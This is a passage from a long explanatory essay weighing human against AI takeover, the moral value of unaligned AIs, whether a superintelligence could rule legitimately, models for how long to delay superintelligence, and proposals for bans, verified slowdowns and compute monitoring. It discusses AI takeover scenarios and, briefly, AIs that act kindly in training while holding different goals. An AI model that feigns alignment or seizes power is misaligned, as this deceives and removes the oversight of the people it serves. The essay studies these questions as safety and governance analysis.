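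### Replies on LessWrong

In a long LessWrong discussion of the forum version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader argued that someone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare the typical future in which people control AI with the typical one in which AI is in control, rather than two dictators. The reader said many human-controlled futures would have no dictator, but wasn't confident that even control by the US government would go well.

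Suppose the correlation is 0.3, so that a human takeover scores 43 and an AI takeover 46, and that human control without a dictator scores 60. Human control is then better on average than an AI takeover unless more than about four in five human-controlled futures end in dictatorship. So a person can agree with Davidson about dictators and still want people to stay in charge.

Another reader narrowed the comparison to AI that is only just misaligned, because alignment work matters most when it makes the difference between just failing and just succeeding. Such an AI probably keeps some human values, which makes it compare better with human rule. A reader called evhub answered that the comparison depends on how hard alignment is. Davidson is probably right if it is easy, but if it is hard, an AI that takes over is likely to have much worse values. evhub expected that rewarding AI mainly for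 results would make alignment hard.

Several readers doubted that today's AI is kind at all, since an AI with different goals might also behave well in training. One reply was that if an AI acts kindly in every situation, it makes no sense to call the kindness a pretense. But no AI has yet taken over the world, so nobody has seen how one would behave right afterward. Borah's AI kings took most of a shared pool once nobody could stop them, which is a small reason to doubt that the kindness would last.

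The readers also disagreed about extinction. Almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI might cause it as a side effect. One reader objected that every human ruler so far has needed other people, as Hitler needed his inner circle, but a dictator with obedient machines could replace almost everyone. The reply was that such a dictator would probably keep some people alive, because most of what people want, whether love or fear, they want from other people.

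If people survive, their situation might improve. Human dictators grow old and sometimes change their minds, which makes a human takeover easier to recover from. This is probably the best reason to prefer a human takeover to an AI takeover, but it gets weaker as technology improves, because a dictator could ask a superintelligence how to live forever and stay in power. Those who think lasting torture would be worse than extinction may still fear a human takeover more.

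### Barnett's impartial view

All these readers judge the AI mainly by human standards. In *Analyzing the Moral Value of Unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett asks why they should. He starts from total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. On this view, a satisfied AI counts as much as a satisfied person. Barnett doesn't see why a person's desire for a luxury watch should matter more than an AI's desire to make a paper clip, if both benefit from getting what they want.

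Barnett doubts that people would fill the future with happy beings, though a standard reply is that they would and an AI wouldn't. Few people are utilitarians, and most spend their money on themselves and their families. When people breed conscious animals in large numbers, it is usually for food. An AI that learned from human writing would probably pick up many human moral ideas, so Barnett thinks it could be more utilitarian than people are.

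Barnett also objects to treating extinction caused by AI like extinction caused by an asteroid. An asteroid would leave nobody behind, but an AI that replaced humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own. Barnett thinks it is prejudice to prefer the human species for its own sake, whatever the AI civilisation was like.

Barnett still doesn't welcome an AI takeover, and supports work on alignment, because the death of everyone alive would be terrible and aligned AI could do living people a great deal of good. The argument is aimed at people who think losing a human future would be far worse than those deaths.

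One reader replied that people should stay in charge for now because they can hand over to AI later, whereas an AI might never hand power back. Barnett called this reasoning arbitrary because people alive today will die and others will replace them either way, so the choice is between kinds of successor. Another reader added that keeping the choice open has value only if later generations would choose well.

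Barnett is right that an impartial person can't give human values extra weight just for being human. But one can also prefer them because we know them better. We know that people are conscious and that many of them care about others, and we know neither about an AI that nobody has built. Human values may be mediocre, but an AI's could be much worse or much better. If handing control to an AI can't be undone, that is a reason to find out which is true before doing it.

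### If AIs are conscious

If what matters is how life feels, a civilisation of AIs without consciousness would be worth nothing, however much it achieved. Barnett thinks this outcome is unlikely. Octopuses are probably conscious, and their last common ancestor with us was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in both lines, it can't be very rare. Leading theories also explain consciousness by the way a mind processes information, and a machine could process information in the same way.

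Scott Alexander is less sure. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he points out that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that current AI has nothing like them. Perhaps only a few ways of processing information produce consciousness, and a superintelligence wouldn't need any of them.

Consciousness wouldn't be enough to make an AI civilisation good. One of Barnett's readers suggested that fear and stress might be useful to a working mind, so conscious AIs could spend much of their time in distress. Human rule also looks worse if AIs are conscious, because people might own billions of them and treat them as tools.

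Some people think an AI's preferences matter even if it feels nothing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is open to this, partly because nobody understands consciousness well enough to rest so much on it. Barnett notes that consciousness matters less on the version of utilitarianism that counts satisfied preferences instead of feelings. But people who agreed that AIs were conscious could still disagree about whether AIs should rule.

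### Whose values should steer the future

Alexander's essay starts from a quarrel at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, where Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital minds. Alexander can imagine siding with either of them. In one scenario, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, make art that people couldn't understand, and remember humanity fondly. In another, a single unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paper clips. He thinks the default outcome is somewhere in between, and that whether it was a catastrophe would depend on the details.

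Even good successors might have no right to replace us by force. Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious and more advanced than people, but he thinks even Page would want humanity to fight back. Wanting to survive an invasion isn't a prejudice, any more than it was for Native Americans facing English colonists. Alexander would be most willing to let AI replace humanity if it didn't want to do so by force.

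This is a good answer to anyone who would accept human extinction in exchange for a better civilisation. It is less useful if the AI harms nobody and just becomes more successful than people. Carlsmith explores that case in *Being Nicer Than Clippy* (2024) by imagining a group of people whose one odd habit is spending their money on paper clips. They are kind, they keep the law, and they are so productive that everyone else gets richer. They also slowly gain most of the world's power, so most of the galaxy's resources will eventually go into paper clips, although everyone else keeps a comfortable place to live.

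Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he doesn't think it would be wrong in the way murder or theft is, or that preventing it would count as self-defence. A liberal society already tolerates stamp collectors and noise music, and he would extend the same tolerance to peaceful AIs with odd values. Tolerance isn't enough by itself, because a world where everyone's property is respected could still contain no love or joy, so someone who cares about those things has to keep enough power to protect them.

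In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, another essay from the same series, Carlsmith applies a common argument about AI to people. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky argued, small differences in a ruler's values could ruin the future. But people's values differ too. Some of Carlsmith's friends, for example, would be content with a perfect moment repeated forever, which Yudkowsky considers worthless. By that standard, few people could be safely trusted with absolute power either.

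Carlsmith concludes that the danger depends largely on how power is distributed. People with very different values live together now because none of them can impose theirs on everyone else. One reader added that if sharing the world with powerful strangers were always bad for us, population growth would be too, yet few people would be better off with only 800 million others. This is reassuring only while power is spread fairly evenly. If AIs had nearly all of it and didn't care about people, having many AIs instead of one wouldn't help people much.

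The same problem could remain even if humans kept control. The writer C. S. Lewis feared that a future generation would learn to design the values of all later ones and become their tyrant. Carlsmith thinks this goes too far, because creating someone who loves joy doesn't enslave them, though rewriting someone's existing mind against their wishes might. Training repeatedly alters an AI, so it could come uncomfortably close to such rewriting if the AI's wishes matter morally. Carlsmith thinks humanity would need to become much wiser before making permanent choices about the future's values, and would need to make them through a fair and inclusive process.

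### Knowing better and having the right to rule

An AI could have better values and better judgement than any human government and still have no right to rule. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls the assumption that knowing better gives someone the right to rule the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he asked the economist Bryan Caplan, who trusts economists more than voters, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors know more about medicine than their patients, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

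Estlund distinguishes authority from legitimacy. A government has authority if its commands create a duty to obey, and it is legitimate if it may rightly issue and enforce them. A superintelligence could have enormous power and make life much better for everyone without having either, and some people would gladly accept its rule in return for a better life.

Estlund thinks a government needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, including mistaken ones. He doesn't require everyone's actual consent, since most citizens of democracies never gave it. Even if the Pope really does know God's will, atheists could reasonably doubt that he does, so his knowledge wouldn't justify forcing them to obey Catholic doctrine. Similarly, an AI's perfect alignment wouldn't give it the right to rule people who could reasonably doubt that it was aligned.

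A jury is an example of a fallible institution that can pass this test. Its verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because the procedure is fair and does better than chance. Estlund defends democracy in the same way and concedes that a more accurate procedure may exist. Showing that an AI makes fewer mistakes is therefore not enough to justify AI government.

Supporters might find a stronger argument in the philosopher Joseph Raz's view of authority, which *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies to superintelligence. For Raz, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They need to judge its record, but they don't need to understand its reasoning. An AI that kept the peace for decades might qualify. But a good record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, as in the case of Governor B.

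Another possible basis is what Estlund calls normative consent. Suppose a friend who has often helped you asks you to help clean a garage under their direction, and it would be wrong to refuse. Estlund thinks you then have a duty to follow their instructions even if you refuse, though they may not force you. Someone could argue likewise that if only an AI government could prevent a nuclear war, it would be wrong to reject it.

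That would require good evidence that the AI was safe and that nothing less drastic would work. Estlund also suspects that reasonable people could never all agree that an undemocratic system would serve justice better. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that normative consent can't establish political authority at all. That would remove both this defence of AI government and Estlund's own defence of democracy.

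### Whether people could take their consent back

People might also vote for an AI government. An AI that won an election would have a better answer to Estlund's question than one that seized power, provided it hadn't threatened or deceived anyone to win. But voters today can't consent on behalf of people born in 2150, so the consent would have to be renewable.

One LessWrong reader proposed an AI "guardian" with a fixed term of office, after which humanity could keep it, choose another model or end the arrangement. Others added that the guardian should be unable to learn or change while in office, since nobody could trust a self-improving AI to stay the same. This would rule out an intelligence explosion under the guardian's control.

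People might be unable to use a right to dismiss the AI, because an AI government might not depend on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to obey. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, the computer scientist David Duvenaud discusses how people could lose this kind of leverage without a coup.

People might also lose the confidence to take power back from a ruling AI. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimate power depends on permission given within a community of rough equals, who can also withhold it. Nobody would feel qualified to overrule a superintelligence, so the permission would become unconditional. The AI might also provide most of the information voters use to judge it. To keep a real choice, people would need their own experts, control over the computers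 the AI runs on, and enough practice at governing to take over again.

The power to dismiss a superintelligence could weaken the main attraction of its rule, which was that it could hold countries to agreements they would otherwise break. If each country could dismiss it at will, a government that wanted to cheat on an arms treaty could dismiss the AI first. If only a worldwide vote could dismiss it, the treaty would be safer, but a country that the AI treated badly might have no way to remove it.

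## Calculations that weigh the risk of AI against the risk of waiting

Waiting to build superintelligence gives people time to make it safer, but meanwhile people keep dying of other causes and humanity stays exposed to background risk. Several researchers have tried to calculate how long it is worth waiting. Their answers range from no time to many decades, depending mostly on whose deaths count and how fast safety improves.

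### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Some writers compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading, because a person who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation could kill the patient immediately, but without one the small daily risk of a fatal heart attack keeps adding up. It may make sense to wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long.

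His simplest calculation allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. People have 40 years left on average if it is never launched. He assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old today if it is launched, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, life expectancy after a launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%.

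The limit depends heavily on how much life people stand to gain. If they would get 60 years instead of 1,400, (1 − x) × 60 exceeds 40 only when x is below 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life now, the limit would be 67%.

A gamble that raises life expectancy isn't always worth taking. As Bostrom points out, few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. His later calculations account for this by counting each extra year of life for less than the one before, which makes the best waits somewhat longer.

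### How long to wait

In reality people could also launch later. Suppose the risk of a launch falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. Waiting another year then improves everyone's odds at the launch, but about 2.5% of people die before they can benefit. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the risk falls. If it falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and p* is about 19%. The table shows the waits this formula gives.

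| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching today gives people now alive an average of 700 more years of life, and waiting 9.4 years raises this to about 910. Waiting until the risk was only 1% would take 37 years, by which time about 60% of them would have died. The average for the whole group would then be about 570 years, which is worse than launching today. The best wait is short when safety research is very fast, because it soon removes most of the risk, and often when it is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

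Other assumptions change how long the wait should be. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. If life after a launch would also be twice as good, there is no reason to wait. Effective anti-ageing drugs would strengthen the case for waiting. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that cuts age-related decline by 90% within five years, after which a 50-year wait would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait does now.

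The best launch date also differs from person to person. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a launch and are less able to wait for a safer one, so a policy that prioritises the worst off would favour an earlier date.

### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest when researchers have a finished system to study but nobody has yet released it. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then diminishing returns. A pause between completion and release would therefore improve safety more than an equally long pause today. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his scenarios, it is often best to finish the system sooner than people otherwise would, and in many of them the best pause before release lasts between a few months and a few years.

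He also adds a safety test each time researchers reduce the risk by another 20%. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its remaining risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. The tests can expose a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are still useful because people can launch sooner after a run of passes and later after a run of failures, if those in charge are willing to act on a failure.

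The advice to pause late assumes a stage at which the system is complete but not yet dangerous. An intelligence explosion could make that stage very short or eliminate it, since a company would already be using the system to build the next one. Unless its rivals also paused, a developer could pause only until they caught up, and Bostrom estimates that the current leader is a few months ahead.

These results count only people who are alive now. Bostrom states that they don't by themselves support any particular policy.

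### What critics object to

Häggström doesn't think this disclaimer is good enough. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that it should hurry if only existing people count. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first, because a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the other analysis is published.

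He also thinks the calculations ignore what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone launched a superintelligence. His guess about the average person may be wrong, but his point about consent is good, and the comparison with surgery strengthens it, since surgeons also need their patients' consent.

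When readers on LessWrong made similar complaints, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view, and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He agreed that people care about their children, which favours waiting, but added that they also care about their parents, which favours hurrying. His reply answers the complaint about families better than the one about consent.

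Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can be read as the share of humanity that dies. One reader objected that, on this reading, killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would be as good as taking a 97% risk of extinction. If future generations matter at all, it would be better, since the survivors could have descendants, yet almost everyone would find it monstrous. Bostrom replied that a risk below the 97% limit raises life expectancy but isn't necessarily acceptable. He added that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that a lottery for survival would leave people very unequal. These replies are fair, but they are also reasons not to judge a launch by life expectancy alone.

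Others pointed out that the model treats death as the worst outcome, although a superintelligence controlled by a cruel elite could be worse. The reader who raised the footnote also worried that the wait would never end, because each year's population would want to wait again. This doesn't happen in the basic model, where p* stays the same while the risk keeps falling. It could happen if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer further delay, a danger Bostrom mentions.

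Perhaps the most damaging criticism came from the same reader, who asked what would change if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. Even this modest concern for the future changes the advice a great deal. In the case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, which would lower the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

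### When future generations count

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how much would be lost by delaying space settlement if every possible future life counts equally. The Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives, which seems like an overwhelming reason to hurry.

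But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would lose at most about 1% of that future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On this view, safety should always take priority over speed when the two conflict.

The same paper found that the person-affecting view gives more weight to speed, because people now alive benefit only if the technology arrives in time to save them. The 2026 calculations work out in detail a position that Bostrom had sketched 23 years earlier, so they are less of a reversal than they appear.

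The calculation behind the figure of 10 million years compares a reduction in risk with lost time. It leaves out other dangers during the delay, so it doesn't show that anyone should wait that long. If the background risk were 0.1% a year, a 100-year wait would carry about a 10% chance that some other catastrophe came first.

### Where the quality of government enters

An invented example, based on a model that Binder published in 2021, shows how this works. Bostrom describes the model as a trade-off between background risk and transition risk, which is the one-off chance that creating superintelligence ends in catastrophe. The aim here is to maximise humanity's chance of survival, without counting how long any individual lives.

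Suppose the transition risk, p, is 20% today and falls continuously at a rate of k a year, while background risk is h a year. A successful launch ends background risk for good. If people launch after t years, humanity's chance of survival is

S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p), where p = 0.2 × e^(−kt).

The first factor is the chance of getting through the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting slightly longer shrinks the first factor at a rate of h. Meanwhile p falls at a rate of kp, so the second factor grows at a proportional rate of kp/(1 − p). Survival is highest when the loss and the gain are equal:

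kp / (1 − p) = h, which gives p = h / (h + k).

People should wait while the transition risk is above this level and launch once it is below. If k is 10% and h is 0.1%, the level is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%, and the risk takes about 30 years to fall to it from 20%.

| Transition risk falls by (k) | Background risk (h) | Launch when p reaches | Best wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
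| 10% a year | 0.1% a year | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 10% a year | 1% a year | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
| 2% a year | 0.1% a year | 5% | 72 years | 89% |
| 2% a year | 1% a year | 33% (p is already lower) | None | 80% |

Launching immediately gives an 80% chance of survival in every row. This is the best possible chance in the last row, where institutions are dangerous and would waste most of a delay.

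Bostrom's 2026 formula is almost the same, except that it measures the harm of waiting by the 2.5% of people who die each year instead of the yearly risk to humanity. When safety improves by about 10% a year, someone who cares only about people now alive should therefore accept a transition risk of about 19%. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival, and puts the yearly background risk at 0.1%, should wait until the transition risk falls to 1%.

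Even if safety improves by just 2% a year, waiting is pointless only when background risk is above 0.5% a year, more than five times Toby Ord's estimate of about 0.09%. A critic of human government could argue that the last row describes the real world, but would have to assume a background risk well above Ord's estimate.

Another weakness in the critic's argument is that the 20% starting risk also depends on how well people govern. If institutions are bad enough to waste a delay, companies are probably also skimping on safety tests. If p therefore starts at 40% instead of 20%, with k still at 2% and h at 1%, waiting helps again, but only slightly. The best wait is about nine years, which raises the chance of survival from 60% to 61%. In this example, using the time well matters far more than choosing the right date. If better institutions raised k to 10%, the best wait would be about 15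 years and the chance of survival would be 78%.

The model leaves out some important possibilities. A botched pause could raise p, for instance by driving research into secret military projects, and then even a low background risk wouldn't justify the pause. The model also assumes that background risk stays constant. Under that assumption people should always launch eventually, because any constant yearly risk adds up to near-certain disaster. If governments could keep reducing background risk towards zero, they might safely wait much longer.

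### What economists add

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk faster economic growth could justify. In one version, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. If every doubling of consumption makes people better off by the same amount, it is best to run the AI for 40 years. If humanity survived, people would then consume 55 times as much as before, but the chance of extinction over those years would be one in three. If the benefits of consumption level off more quickly, as many economists assume, it is best to stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it is best not to start in either case.

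Jones also considers a one-time risk at launch. When the benefits of consumption level off in this way, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only about 7%. AI that raised growth to 10% a year would justify a risk of about 5%. If it also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years instead of 100, the justifiable risk would rise to 29%. Jones and Bostrom therefore both tolerate large risks mainly because of what AI might do for medicine.

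One of Jones's results seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. When he gives much more weight to the future and AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. This is because he compares using AI with never using it, so rejecting it means shorter lives for every later generation. If society could have the same medicine more safely a few decades later, most of the argument for taking such a high risk would disappear. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research and that it may be best to delay AI until that research has reduced the risk.

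Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, suggested that humanity might be in a "time of perils", with enough technology to destroy itself but not yet enough wealth to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster progress can help people get through such a period. If a certain level of technology carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is about 18% if people take 40 years to move past it, but under 10% if they take 20. Stopping at that level would be worst, since the risk would continue forever. Richer societies also tend to be willing to give up more consumption for safety.

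This works for dangers that last as long as a technology remains at a certain level, such as the risk of nuclear war, but less well for transition risk. Speeding up doesn't change the total risk from inventions if each is equally dangerous however quickly it arrives, but can increase it if haste makes each one more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also describe a case in which safety policy improves on a fixed schedule, regardless of technological progress. Faster progress can then reduce the chance of long-term survival from above zero to zero.

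Trammell and Aschenbrenner think acceleration usually increases risk only if there are "sufficiently extreme policy failures" or if speed is itself dangerous. An intelligence explosion could easily involve both, because legislatures would still take years to pass laws and researchers would have less time to catch mistakes. In a newer version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may well be high. That is a good reason not to stop technological progress altogether, but a much weaker reason to squeeze a decade of AI research into a year.

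## Slowing, stopping or going ahead, and what each asks of institutions

Even if a ten-year wait were best in theory, someone would have to enforce it on rival companies and governments. The main options, each of which relies on institutions to do something hard, are an enforced ban on superintelligence, a slowdown that countries can verify, using limited AI tools to help people govern better first, and going ahead at full speed.

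| Course | What institutions would have to do |
|---|---|
| Enforced ban | Watch nearly all advanced chips, restrict research and confront any country that refuses, perhaps for decades |
| Verified slowdown | Inspect rivals' data centres and raise a shared limit on AI step by step for about a decade |
| Limited tools first | Act on the tools' advice, and stop companies from building something more powerful |
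| Full speed | Align each new system while racing, and adapt laws and economies within months |

### An enforced ban

Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by their MIRI colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others (2025), describes how one might operate. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The ban's limit is low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing AI.

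Governments would find chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few people. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a limit of about eight in *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, on their book's website.

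A limit on chips won't work for long if better algorithms let each chip do more. Suppose a dangerous AI needs 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year. After 13 years, 12 chips would be enough, and anyone could legally own them. The proposal therefore also bans research that would make AI training more efficient. That ban would be much harder to enforce, because some of this research needs little equipment and is harder to detect than a data centre.

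In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no government would want to cheat once it understood that superintelligence would kill its own people too. If necessary, they would enforce the treaty with military force against governments that didn't understand this, citing the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. But they concede that a country might take the risk if it believed AI had a 95% chance of bringing it wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. This is a large concession because many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, according to Scher and colleagues.

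Inspections matter more if leaders are less afraid of extinction. Suppose a government rates life under the ban at 60, winning the race at 100 and extinction at 0. If nobody could catch it cheating, it would keep to the ban only if it put the chance of extinction above 40%. If it put the chance at 10%, undetected cheating would be worth 90 on average. If getting caught led to sanctions or an attack that left the government at 30, inspectors would need more than a 50% chance of catching it to make cheating worth less than complying.

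Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they don't think the political will exists. They accept that it would give up some of AI's benefits and create some risk of authoritarian rule, though less than the present course does.

### A verified slowdown

The best-known plan for a slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The forecasters who wrote it call it a recommendation, not a prediction. One of them, Larsen, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

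Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the two countries wouldn't have to trust each other. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow every new chip. The forecasters estimate that governments could also trace 98.5% of the existing ones. Both countries would move their chips to licensed data centres that the other could inspect, using monitoring technology that would take a year or two to develop. They would then raise the permitted level of AI together, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment.

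Under the plan, each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check that it did, so the plan doesn't need a world government. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, explains this in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

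Money is therefore not the main obstacle. A deal has to last, and Alexander points out that the Iran nuclear agreement barely survived two years. The planners don't want to go much slower, partly for that reason and partly because a country could secretly train AI on the missing 1.5% of chips. They calculate, however, that the country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

If the deal collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps 10 to 100 times as much computing power as before, so progress would be even faster. Kokotajlo wants countries to respond to a collapse by destroying the data centres they built during the deal, but they would have to do so when they trusted each other least.

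AI would still disrupt society during the slowdown. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37, and everyone else depends on a "citizens' dividend" that Congress would have had to pass. The plan needs governments that can both restrain AI and cope with much of its effect on society. Its authors give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

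Chan and colleagues ask for less at the start. They want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their AI is improving and what goes wrong, because an explosion could begin inside a company before outsiders noticed. Governments could then set conditions for expanding automated research, such as reliable monitoring, or limit how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period. They could also arrange with data centres to pause particular research jobs without switching everything off.

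National regulators could do much of this without a treaty. They would have to prepare early, because an explosion would outpace normal lawmaking, and they would have to act when the warnings came. Chan and colleagues also worry that a government might use such powers to slow every company except its favourite.

Preparing the means to slow down is easier to support than slowing down now. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan favour measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. They report that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies have signed a letter asking the government to support work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

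### Limited tools and the false choice

People who argue for going ahead often present superintelligence and stagnation as the only options. Critics commonly object that people could use limited AI tools instead. If the tools also improved people's judgement, later decisions about more powerful AI would be safer.

The Habermas Machine and the simple formula that Koster's team derived from an AI are some evidence for this. *AI 2040* also relies on AI forecasters to show voters and politicians what their choices would lead to.

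One reply is that such tools may not be enough. A government can use them to count its rival's warheads, but they can't make either government want fewer. Destructive technology might also spread faster than tools could improve institutions, so that only something much more powerful could contain it. This is possible, but anyone who relies on it has to show that vaccines, sensors and better inspections would fail, and that a superintelligence would arrive safely and in time.

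The tools may also not stay limited, because a model that writes good software for a hospital can write software for building the next model. Even under MIRI's proposed ban, Scher and colleagues expect that models trained at the legal limit would be more capable than today's models of the same size, because algorithms would probably improve before any agreement took effect.

Governments could instead restrict how companies use AI. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's, and suggests requiring them to use, for example, 80% of their computing power for customers and only 20% for research. This would slow AI self-improvement while still giving people useful tools. But choosing limited tools would still require governments to enforce a law against the leading companies. Without such a law, the companies would keep racing to improve their AI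 while they supplied the tools.

### Could weak institutions enforce a pause?

Critics of human government can pose a dilemma for people who want a pause. Institutions too weak to govern well are also too weak to enforce a pause. If they can enforce one, they aren't so weak, and the world doesn't need a superintelligence to rescue it. This second possibility is just as much a problem for the critics, because their case for superintelligence relies on institutions being weak.

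Some tasks are much easier for institutions than others, but the dilemma treats institutional strength as a single quantity. To enforce a pause, governments would have to restrain a few companies that depend on scarce chips in enormous buildings. To govern a world transformed by AI, they would have to support people who had lost their jobs, keep track of new weapons and stop the owners of AI from seizing power, all at once. A government could manage the first task and fail at the second. Success in enforcing a pause would also be little evidence of whether it could save a fishery.

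Having few companies to restrain helps, as it did with the Montreal Protocol, and scarce chips make it possible to verify an agreement. But the parties still have to want to sign one. Nuclear arms control also involves only a few governments, and missile silos are hard to hide, yet the last major treaty between the United States and Russia has expired.

Kokotajlo thinks governments have more reason to sign an agreement about AI than they had with nuclear weapons. A country's own AI might turn on it, which its warheads are very unlikely to do. A president might also use superintelligence to become dictator at home, which can't easily be done with nuclear weapons. Leaders would have a selfish reason to hold back if they believed their own AI might turn on them. The risk of dictatorship gives citizens a reason to support a deal, though an ambitious president might see it as a reason to continue.

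One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* doubted that politicians would see things this way by 2028, since most of them treat AI and China as separate issues. The reader thought a government that did take superintelligence seriously might just take over the companies, which would be popular and simpler than a treaty. A takeover would leave fewer organisations to restrain, but it would also give control of the technology to the people best placed to misuse it.

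Going ahead at full speed also relies on institutions, because companies would have to judge whether each new system was safe. Anyone who thinks governments are too short-sighted to run a pause would also need to explain why companies in a race would do better.

One practical advantage of going ahead is that nobody has to agree to it, so it is what will happen if every other plan fails. That makes it the most feasible course but not a safer one, because institutions that had just failed to agree on something simpler would still have to keep AI under control. However, the same institutions might also mismanage a pause.

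### What companies have done

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI's abilities. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal.

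On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called this a substantial delay, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calculates for the AI Futures Project that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic is delaying one training run while its other research continues.

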